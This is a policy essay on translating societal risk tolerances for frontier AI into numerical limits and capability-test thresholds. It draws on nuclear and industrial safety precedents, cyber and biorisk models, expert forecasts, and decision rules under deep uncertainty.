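Asking people directly about AI produces clear opinions but few numbers that could be used to set a risk tolerance. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. "Proven safe" could mean a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster to one respondent and 1 in a billion to another, so the survey shows that most respondents favor caution but not how much risk they would accept.

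A survey that offered probabilities would have another problem, because James Hammitt and John Graham showed in 1999 that people's stated willingness to pay for safety barely reflects the size of the risk reduction. Someone who would pay $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 may offer nearly as much to remove a risk of 1 in a million. Pollsters could therefore get very different limits from the same people by changing the probabilities on the questionnaire.

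People also care about more than the number of deaths. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* starts from the finding that they fear some causes of death considerably more than others. After four young people died in a canoeing accident in 1993, HSE's parent body consulted the public about licensing adventure activities. The historical risk of death was low, but people expected a very high standard of care from anyone looking after young people. They therefore wanted strict licensing, which the government introduced.

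The public can reasonably make that decision, even if an economist might call it inefficient. UK government guidance on fatal risks recommends both a technical analysis and explicit steps to find out what concerns people and why. For AI, a panel of citizens who had time to hear the evidence could say whether they would treat 100,000 deaths as more than a thousand times worse than 100, and whether an attack is worse than an accident. Analysts could then turn those answers into an exponent and a limit, so panel members wouldn't have to pick between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million from intuition.

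### Harms that could end humanity

The UK's Health and Safety Executive recognises that society may refuse some risks because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this would rule out anything with any chance of ending humanity. A usable rule needs a probability below which such a risk can be ignored, and physicists have argued about what that probability should be.

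During the Second World War, scientists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With a little over 2 billion people alive at the time, a risk at that limit amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. The work continued because calculations had persuaded the scientists that ignition was practically impossible.

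The physicist Adrian Kent examined the same question for particle colliders in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). Some people feared that a new collider on Long Island might produce a kind of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also calculated upper bounds on the risk from astronomical evidence, since cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. One group put the chance below 2 in 100 million and suggested that this bound alone was reassuring enough.

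Kent multiplied that bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious bound allowed up to 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with how governments already controlled radiation hazards. Even if future generations count for nothing, the answer was about 1 in 10^15 a year, or about six expected deaths in a million years. Kent thought there was a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude smaller if future lives count and people are averse to catastrophe.

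Extending the HSE criterion in inverse proportion to all 8 billion people now alive gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year, and the inverse-square rule gives roughly 1 in 10^20. Kent's figure lies between them. The median respondent in a 2023 survey of AI experts put the chance of an extinction-level event from AI at 5%, according to Lawfare. That isn't a yearly figure and many people dispute it, but no plausible correction would close the gap, since 5% is 40 billion times the loosest of these limits.

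Proposals for AI have borrowed the practice of calculating a risk more readily than the practice of setting a limit on it. In 2025 Max Tegmark and three students at MIT urged developers to estimate a "Compton constant", their name for the probability that humanity loses control of very advanced AI. A published estimate would be useful, but someone would still have to set a limit to compare it with.

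There are two serious objections to applying Kent's limit to AI. The first is that nobody could show that a model meets it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a safety argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake and, if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 10 million, however small a number the argument produces. Collider physicists could fall back on natural evidence from cosmic rays, but no such evidence exists for AI.

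The other objection is that humanity could give up more by forgoing advanced AI than by forgoing a collider. A collider produces knowledge, which physicists could have waited for, while advanced AI might help prevent pandemics or other disasters that could themselves end humanity. A model with a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction would be worth having if it reduced other extinction risks by more than that, but Kent's limit would forbid it. A developer making this argument would need good evidence that the reduction is real and that no safer system could provide it.

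Nuclear regulators rely less on tiny probabilities when dealing with their own worst case. ONR asks operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" any accident with a large or early release of radiation. An operator can show that the accident is physically impossible. Otherwise it must show, with a high degree of confidence, that the design makes the accident extremely unlikely, and it must have safeguards at several levels. For AI, a developer might show that a model lacks an ability that every known route to extinction requires, or that it runs where it can't act on the outside world. Such an argument wouldn't prove a risk of 1 in 10^15, but an outsider could test each part of it. If the developer can't make the argument, a limit anywhere near Kent's would rule out building or releasing the model.

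### Whether such numbers are falsely precise

A risk limit can be as exact as 1 in 10 million, even for an epidemic nobody has seen, because it is a decision rather than an estimate. Laws can set the voting age at 18 for the same reason, although nobody matures on a particular birthday. Such precision deserves suspicion in an estimate of a model's actual risk, because an estimate is a claim about the world.

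The figures are also less precise than they look. In the worked example, the choice of exponent changed the answer by a factor of 2,000, so the difference between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 12 million is meaningless. Setting a limit mostly means choosing an order of magnitude. That is still far more informative than a word such as "low", which readers can interpret in ways that differ by several orders of magnitude.

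Even so, people do misuse numerical criteria. HSE calls its own criteria guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense", not rigid benchmarks. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by risk consultants in British industry, criticises how companies apply them. In July 2026 ONR (2026) proposed renaming its "numerical targets" as "risk indicators", to make clear that inspectors use them to decide where to concentrate and that they aren't goals for operators. It plans to revise the framework again once a government panel on tolerable nuclear risk has reported.

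Koessler and colleagues add that a risk limit gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps on the path to harm, so that no single assessor can easily sway the overall estimate. Because the estimates are so unreliable, they would for now use risk limits to inform decisions but not to determine them.

A developer can also avoid false precision by publishing the range of its estimate beside the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10 million a year. A range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million spans a factor of ten but is entirely below the limit. A range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 extends above the limit, so it doesn't show that the model complies, even if its midpoint is 1 in 10 million.

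## Turning a tolerance into test thresholds

A limit of 1 in 10 million a year applies to epidemics, while an evaluation measures things like how many novices finish a laboratory task. A risk model connects the two. In the simplest model, the risk is the product of four factors, so anyone who can estimate three of them can calculate the highest value of the fourth that keeps the risk within the limit.

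### From a yearly limit to a success rate

Take again an epidemic that someone starts deliberately with a model's help, and suppose it kills at least 100,000 people. The yearly risk is roughly:

R = N × u × p × s

Here N is the number of people who seriously try in a year, and u is the share of them who use the model. An attempt succeeds if it ends in the release of a working pathogen. The chance that an attempt with the model succeeds is p, and s is the share of successful attacks that kill at least 100,000 people. If the tolerance limits expected deaths instead, s becomes the average number of deaths per successful attack.

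Replacing R with the tolerance T and rearranging gives the highest acceptable success rate:

p = T / (N × u × s)

Suppose, using invented figures, that five people attempt an attack each year, 40% of them use the model, and one in ten successful attacks kills at least 100,000 people. Multiplying these three figures gives 0.2, so the success rate can be at most five times the tolerance.

| Tolerance per year | Highest acceptable success rate | People who would all have to fail in a trial to show it |
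|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 6 million |

The last column uses a statistical rule of thumb. If n people all fail at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The laboratory trial of novices had 77 people in its AI group, so even if all of them had failed, the trial could have supported only the loosest tolerance in the table.

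Evaluators can make more progress by testing one step of an attack and estimating the others. Suppose the steps outside the laboratory, such as avoiding the police, succeed 1 time in 100. Under a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, up to 0.5% of users could succeed in the laboratory, and a trial of 600 people could check that. But this threshold depends on the success rate of the other steps, which no trial measured. If that rate is 1 in 10, the laboratory threshold falls to 0.05%.

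The factors also affect one another. More people may attempt an attack if a model makes success more likely, so N may rise with p. The formula also counts every attack in which someone used the model, including those that would have succeeded anyway. To get the marginal risk, an analyst replaces p with the difference between the chance of success with the model and the chance without it.

### Uncertainty and the margin

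Nobody knows most of these factors to within a factor of two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for estimating risk despite this uncertainty. Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into factors and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick test results to serve as indicators and ask experts how each result would change the factors. Experts give a most likely value and a range for every factor. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to produce a range of possible risks.

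Suppose each of the four factors could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than its central estimate. If all four were off by that much in the same direction, their product would be off by a factor of 10,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the product could plausibly be a hundred times higher or lower than its central estimate. But the errors may not be independent, because an expert who overrates terrorists' skill will probably overrate several factors at once.

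A developer who wants to be 95% confident of staying within the limit would therefore have to keep its central estimate 100 times below it. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the threshold for the success rate falls from 0.5% to 0.005%. The margin matters even to a developer who cares only about the average risk. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a few very high values pull the average up, so a median estimate that just met the tolerance would mean an average risk about 50 times the tolerance.

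Test thresholds need a further margin because attackers may get more out of a model than testers did. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of simulated cyberattacks in which models did up to 59% better when testers let them process ten times as much text, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. If a threshold doesn't specify the computing budget, a model that stays below it in testing may exceed it for someone with a larger budget. Models can also improve between tests, and a developer that waits until a model reaches the danger point has no time left to build safeguards.

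### Pairing test results with safeguards

A model that exceeds the acceptable success rate may still be safe to release if its safeguards keep attackers from using that ability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the required strength of safeguards in advance. It pairs a key risk indicator, which signals danger and is usually a test score, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Once a model reaches a given score, the developer must show that its safeguards meet the corresponding level, or pause development until it can.

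The tolerance determines how effective the safeguards must be for a model of a given ability. In the invented example, a model with a 5% success rate and no safeguards would create a risk of 1 in 100 a year. To meet a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If they stop only 99%, the developer has to restrict access, remove some of the model's ability or persuade whoever set the tolerance to accept ten times more risk.

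The control indicator needs to measure the share of determined attackers the safeguards defeat. The share of dangerous requests they block can be a poor guide to that. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and each request has the same independent 1% chance of success, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Campos and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safeguard: protection against theft of the model, limits on what users can do with it, and methods that give positive evidence that a very capable model is safe. As of early 2025, they knew of no method of the third kind that gave strong guarantees. They also let a developer divide its total risk tolerance among different risks. A developer that wants to improve its model's programming could accept more cyber risk, but would then have to accept less risk in other areas.

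Their example uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60%, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They call the example fictional and concede in a footnote that such links are still hard to establish. A real threshold of 60% would have needed replacing, because within about a year and a half the best models were solving around 93% of Cybench. Anterola and colleagues report that figure and rejected Cybench as an indicator because of it.

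Company frameworks already use the same if-then form, but they seldom include the calculation that links the test result to the safeguard. Stelling and colleagues ask developers to use risk modelling to show why meeting the safeguard target keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. Without that step, a company can choose a test and a safeguard that are each reasonable but barely related.

### Cyberattacks, where data can correct the estimates

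*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on discussions of a common standard among experts from government, industry and research, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and fixing the response to each tier in advance. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Where estimates are too uncertain for numbers, it proposes describing the tiers through scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions of it lower down. Tiers based only on a model's abilities would be a last resort.

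Cybersecurity is their best candidate for numerical estimates. Analysts know roughly how much damage cybercrime already does, and many victims report attacks. Small harms will also probably appear before large ones, because poorly defended systems are breached first, so analysts can correct a bad estimate before the large ones occur.

SaferAI tried the full calculation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modeling nine kinds of attack and linking the models to scores on two tests. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers asked each expert for about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and the experts revised their answers after a group discussion. This took so much work that the researchers used a language model,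 playing five different experts, to make the estimates for the other eight kinds of attack.

In seven of the nine models, AI from late 2025 raised the estimated damage. But the human experts gave much higher estimates than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as high. One human expert's estimate was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The ranges also widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so the estimates are least reliable for the AI systems that most need a threshold. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics can point to the step they dispute.

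Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added damage below a limit of $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release allows.

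The $1 billion figure comes from a California law, where it applies to damage from a single incident, whereas the $68 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues point out this mismatch and say they chose the model's other settings themselves. They trust only the broad result that damage from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of the baseline. Even that result leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI. If defenders cancelled out all the added phishing and similar crime, about $18 billion would remain.

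Their proposed test threshold is much simpler than this calculation. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model before 2026 had done so. In the results they collected, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

Anterola and colleagues' rule requires a statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero. A single success is enough, so in practice the rule is that the model must succeed at least once. This will rarely cause a false alarm, but it can easily miss a capable model, because one that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about 30%. They also say that the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. They justify it by a visible jump in ability, so the tolerance explains why the jump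 matters but doesn't determine where the threshold is set.

### Biological attacks, where it can't

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons but could not find a defensible threshold. Nobody can observe how often modern attackers succeed at a sophisticated biological attack, because almost no attempts are on record. Existing tests also focus on knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, and none covers the whole path to an attack.

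Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can mislead here too. If an attacker has three independent ways past an obstacle and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. An analyst who models only one route will underestimate the risk. For now, Anterola and colleagues describe a future threshold. It would apply when attackers' success at least doubles at the 90th percentile of simulated outcomes, with the gains at the stages that currently stop people. The expert estimates for those stages don't exist yet.

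In a more specific attempt, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by one to five people acting without a larger organisation. It multiplies the number of people of various educational backgrounds, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share that screening and police would fail to stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic (more than 10,000 deaths), and the number of deaths.

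Righetti then describes a hypothetical worrying test result. In a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (plausible range 0.15% to 13%). Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

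This calculation converts something a trial can measure into a yearly probability. Working backwards from the borrowed limit shows how strict it is. The inverse-proportion rule allows a 1 in a million chance per year of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. If risk rises in proportion to uplift, AI could add only about 0.001 percentage points to the share of graduates who succeed. That share starts at about 1% in Righetti's model, so a trial would have to distinguish 1% from 1.001%. This would take about a billion people in each group, and the model assumes there are only 20 million such graduates.

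### The 2025 forecasting study

Researchers can ask experts to estimate the whole probability directly instead of building it up from parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest study of this kind, from 2025. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in predicting world events estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how various AI advances and safeguards would change that chance.

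| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk | Increase over baseline | Increase compared with 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | None | Not applicable |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 120,000 times |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.95 points | 95,000 times |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 10,000 times |

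Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models' weights (the files needed to run them) private and protect the models against tricks that bypass their refusals, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. With these safeguards, the experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. The experts were not asked to apply the same safeguards to the 1.5% scenario, so subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% would not give the safeguards' effect.

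Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. AI therefore already had the capability that the experts estimated would increase the risk fivefold.

The forecasters would not necessarily have said 1.5% on learning o3's score. A conditional forecast also covers whatever tends to accompany the condition, and someone who imagines AI reaching that level may also imagine other advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after the laboratory trial found little benefit for novices. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak would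 double. That link is much weaker than simple multiplication implies, which is sensible because laboratory skill is only one obstacle and some epidemics would have other causes.

### Why the estimates exceed the limit so far

Even with safeguards, the increase in the experts' estimates is 10,000 times the limit of 1 in 10 million a year. The limit, the estimates or the way companies release models could be wrong.

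The limit is easy to criticize because it comes from a rule for a single industrial site, while the forecast covers every epidemic that people might cause anywhere. The baseline of 0.3% alone is 30,000 times the limit, so the world would exceed it even without further progress in AI. But only a few developers build frontier models. If five of them shared the safeguarded increase equally, each would add a 1 in 5,000 chance a year. HSE tolerates that chance at a chemical works for an accident that kills 50 people, and this epidemic would kill at least 2,000 times as many. A government could choose a limit that loose, but only by giving almost no weight to the additional deaths.

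The estimates could also be wrong, and they are hard to check against history. Eighty years without such an epidemic would be compatible with any yearly chance up to about 4%, and even that record is uncertain because the influenza pandemic of 1977 may have begun with an accidental release. People are also poor at telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, and specialists who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may worry more than most. The general forecasters and Righetti's model produced similar estimates, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute helped to run Righetti's survey and both studies drew on the same small field.

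Current practice meets the limit only if the experts overestimated the risk by a factor of thousands. They could have, since the event is so rare, but none of the company frameworks gives a lower probability, let alone evidence for one. Current practice also doesn't meet the conditions behind the 0.4% estimate, because the United States has no general requirement to screen DNA orders and anyone can download capable open-weight models.

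So the borrowed limit can't yet serve as a pass mark, because no test could show that a model meets it. But the forecasts exceed the limit by so much that, unless specialists are overestimating the danger enormously, AI companies are adding a risk that a safety regulator would not accept from a factory. The forecasts are also good enough for some decisions that don't require a limit. Cutting the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the safeguards would be worth up to $8.5 billion a year, or $850 million if the experts were ten times too pessimistic.

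### Signs of a bad translation

A threshold fails if no test can show whether a model has crossed it. A threshold that depends on distinguishing 1% of graduates from 1.001% is an extreme example, but Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" has the same defect. The remedy is to specify the test, the conditions and the number of attempts before testing the model.

A test can also be precise but have no established link to harm. xAI's limit on dishonest answers was easy to check but did not measure the chance of a disaster. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) found that no existing cybersecurity test linked its scores to a concrete threat, such as a model carrying out a ransomware attack alone. A developer should be able to say which step in the risk model a higher score would change, and roughly by how much.

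Guesses are unavoidable in this work, but they become harmful when someone presents them as data. The 1.5% figure is the median of 46 opinions about an imagined situation, but it looks like a measurement when quoted without that explanation. Calculations can hide guesses too. Anterola and colleagues divided their $500 billion among ten kinds of cybercrime so that the parts would add up to the total, and they warn readers not to treat the parts as separate evidence. Without that warning, a reader might think the total confirms the parts. A useful check is to ask what observation would make the analyst change a number. If none would, the number is an assumption and needs a wide range.

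### The 2024 advice, and whether it still holds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies state a risk tolerance, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They thought a tolerance was the better foundation because it is expressed in terms of what people care about, but they did not trust risk estimates enough to base decisions on it. They cited US nuclear regulation as a precedent, since officials there use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate. If risk estimates for AI improved, tolerances could play a more direct part in release decisions.

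Later researchers have pushed towards that more direct approach. Caputo and colleagues would place systems in tiers by expected harm wherever it can be quantified, and Campos and colleagues would stop development if safeguards can't keep risk within the tolerance. But those who have done the calculations remain cautious. Murray and colleagues warn against relying on their exact figures, and Anterola and colleagues cite the 2024 advice in saying that their cyber threshold should not be the sole basis for release decisions. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the use of capability thresholds in place of risk criteria among the field's unsolved problems.

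The advice still holds for biology, where nothing can correct a bad estimate. For cyberattacks, the case for giving estimates a more direct role is growing, because if a forecast of tens of billions of dollars in extra damage is right, the damage should show up in crime figures. Analysts have now published worked models in both fields, so a company can no longer say that nobody knows how to connect a test to a probability.

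However, the advice doesn't cover cases where a model is below its capability threshold but the risk estimate is far above the tolerance. A company that uses the tolerance only to "inform" its decision could release such a model without ever explaining why. It could avoid this by committing in advance to move the threshold whenever the whole range of the risk estimate is above the tolerance.

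## Weighing present harms with uncertain future ones

A developer that has decided how much epidemic risk to accept must still decide how much effort to put into that risk compared with harm that is already happening. People use AI models to commit fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of others without their consent. Chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice, and employers and lenders may rely on models that treat one group of applicants worse than another. Investigators can find the victims of these harms and try to count them, but the risk of a future epidemic has to be estimated, and experts disagree about how likely one is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which estimated that laboratory accidents could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Critics heavily contested even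 that wide range.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its effects. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

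The evidence on present harms has gaps too. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. They also left out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition of their review had covered, to concentrate on new risks from the most capable models. That was a reasonable way to divide the work with other bodies, including a UN scientific panel, but readers can't use the review to compare discrimination with a biological attack.

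### Two harms and one budget

Suppose, using invented figures, that bad medical advice from chatbots kills 200 to 400 people a year. Suppose also that an epidemic someone starts with a model's help would kill a million people, and that experts put its yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The epidemic's expected toll is then 10 to 1,000 deaths a year. At the low end of that range, bad advice causes at least 20 times as many expected deaths as the epidemic, while at the high end the epidemic causes at least two and a half times as many as bad advice.

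One response is to use the middle of the range, which can be calculated in more than one way. If every probability in the range is equally likely, the epidemic's average toll is about 505 deaths a year, more than the 300 or so from bad advice. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the average is about 215, which is fewer than bad advice causes. Both calculations treat the experts' disagreement even-handedly, but they rank the harms differently. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) calls giving unknown probabilities equal weight "essentially arbitrary".

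Discounting changes the estimate much less than the hundredfold disagreement about probability does. Economists often reduce future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. If the epidemic risk begins ten years from now, a rate of 3% multiplies its expected toll by 1/1.03^10, or about 0.74, which lowers the range from 10–1,000 deaths a year to about 7–744. Shrinking the toll by a factor of 100 would take about 156 years of discounting at that rate.

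People also disagree about whether to discount lives at all. It makes sense to discount money if people will be richer in future, but it doesn't follow that a death in ten years matters less than a death today. In the example, a developer need not settle this dispute, because if bad advice kills 300 people a year, discounting changes the ranking only when the probability of the epidemic is between about 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 2,500.

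A developer usually has to choose between measures, and spending on the larger harm isn't always better. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes. An advice programme would prevent a fifth of the deaths from bad advice, or 40 to 80 a year. A biosecurity programme would halve the chance of the epidemic, preventing 5 to 500 expected deaths a year. If bad advice causes 300 deaths a year, the biosecurity programme prevents more deaths whenever the yearly chance of the epidemic is above about 1 in 8,300. At 1 in 5,000, the epidemic causes 200 expected deaths a year, fewer than bad advice does, but halving its chance prevents 100 while the advice programme prevents 60.

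### When tiny probabilities dominate

Expected value can be calculated for any probability and any size of harm, including absurd ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future human lives. If extinction would prevent all of them, a measure that lowers its chance by one in a trillion saves 10,000 expected lives, far more than either programme. Anybody who can describe a large enough disaster could then claim the whole budget. In Bostrom's story "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed mugger promises a man an astronomical reward in return for his wallet. The man thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie, but he hands over the wallet because the reward multiplied by the tiny chance of receiving it is still worth more than the wallet.

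One remedy is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as 1 in a billion. But a thousand separate hazards just below the cut-off add up to a risk of nearly 1 in a million, so the cut-off would have to apply to their total. Someone also has to choose the cut-off. Sunstein discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal to consider only "realistic" threats, and points out that anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must already have at least a rough idea of its probability.

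The epidemic in the example isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because even the lowest estimate, 1 in 100,000 a year, adds up to about 1 in 2,000 over 50 years, and people sensibly insure against risks of that size. The objection is stronger against arguments that multiply a minute probability by trillions of future lives. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe don't rely on such arguments, because they think the probability is a few per cent or more. Their critics may be right that little evidence supports those estimates, but that is a different objection from Pascal's mugging.

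### Precaution and the worst case

Governments accepted long ago that they may act against a threat without waiting for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. It also quotes the stronger 1998 Wingspread statement, which calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment.

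The Rio wording supports spending something to prevent the epidemic, even though nobody knows how likely it is. It doesn't help determine how much to spend, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires knowing that probability. The Wingspread wording applies to both bad advice and the epidemic, so it doesn't determine which programme to fund. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objected that strong precaution is "literally paralyzing", because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. In the example, funding biosecurity leaves people to die from bad advice, while funding the advice programme leaves the chance of an epidemic twice as high as it could be.

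One way to avoid this paralysis is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. The first gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble is clearly wiser.

Gardiner took three conditions for using the rule from the philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the person choosing cares little about the gains they would give up, and the other options could end in an outcome they can hardly accept. The epidemic clearly meets the last condition. Whether the condition about gains holds depends on the safeguard. A filter that occasionally inconveniences a biologist sacrifices little, but a halt to AI development would sacrifice what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains in terms of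 money, health, safety and more". The condition about probabilities holds only partly, because the experts at least agree on a range.

Sunstein therefore suggests that regulators weigh how much worse the worst case is against how much they lose by avoiding it. In his example, a new technology could produce net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it. Sunstein thinks the regulator might sensibly allow it, because the possible gain is enormous and society can easily absorb the loss. He also notes that earlier writers applied worst-case reasoning to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

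Applied strictly, maximin surprisingly favours the advice programme in the example. The biosecurity programme makes the epidemic less likely but no less deadly, so the worst outcome under either programme is a year in which the epidemic happens. With 400 deaths a year from bad advice, that year would bring 1,000,400 deaths under the biosecurity programme and 1,000,320 under the advice programme. Maximin ignores probabilities, so making the epidemic less likely doesn't affect the choice. The rule would favour a measure that limited the epidemic's size, such as a stockpile of protective masks.

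A less extreme rule is to choose the programme with the lower worst-case expected toll across the experts' range of probabilities. That toll is 1,320 deaths a year under the advice programme and 900 under the biosecurity programme, so the rule favours biosecurity. Another version, α-maxmin, also counts the best case, in which the expected tolls are 170 and 205 respectively. The decision-maker chooses how much weight to give the worst case, and biosecurity is the better choice if that weight is above about 8%. Almost any cautious person would therefore choose biosecurity, but only because the experts' range extends as high as 1 in 1,000.

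### Decisions that work across the range

Some economists think people always have probabilities to work with. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal what they expect. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He thinks regulators can also make choices about a new technology without knowing the odds.

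Legal scholars and economists have several names for this position. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on legal decisions, Weisbach (2015) treats Knightian uncertainty, ambiguity and deep uncertainty as the same thing. Here, deep uncertainty means experts can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision-making for such cases. Analysts simulate how a proposed plan would perform in many possible futures, without first agreeing on a forecast, and look for the conditions under which it fails. Then they change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. A good plan performs acceptably across most of the futures, even if another plan would be better in any one of them. Legal Planet's *Cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022) recommends that analysts consider this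 method, along with α-maxmin, when they compare scenarios.

In the example, two futures show the most that each programme could lose by being the wrong choice.

| Future | Expected deaths a year with the advice programme | Expected deaths a year with the biosecurity programme |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic chance 1 in 100,000; 400 deaths from bad advice | 330 | 405 |
| Epidemic chance 1 in 1,000; 200 deaths from bad advice | 1,160 | 700 |

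Wrongly funding biosecurity could result in up to 75 avoidable deaths a year, compared with up to 460 for wrongly funding the advice programme. Biosecurity is the more robust choice by this measure, and the developer has reached that answer without deciding which probability is most likely.

The method also leaves the experts with an easier question to answer. The biosecurity programme is better if the chance of the epidemic is above a break-even point. That point is between 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 6,250, depending on how many people die from bad advice. Experts who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is well above that point, or well below it.

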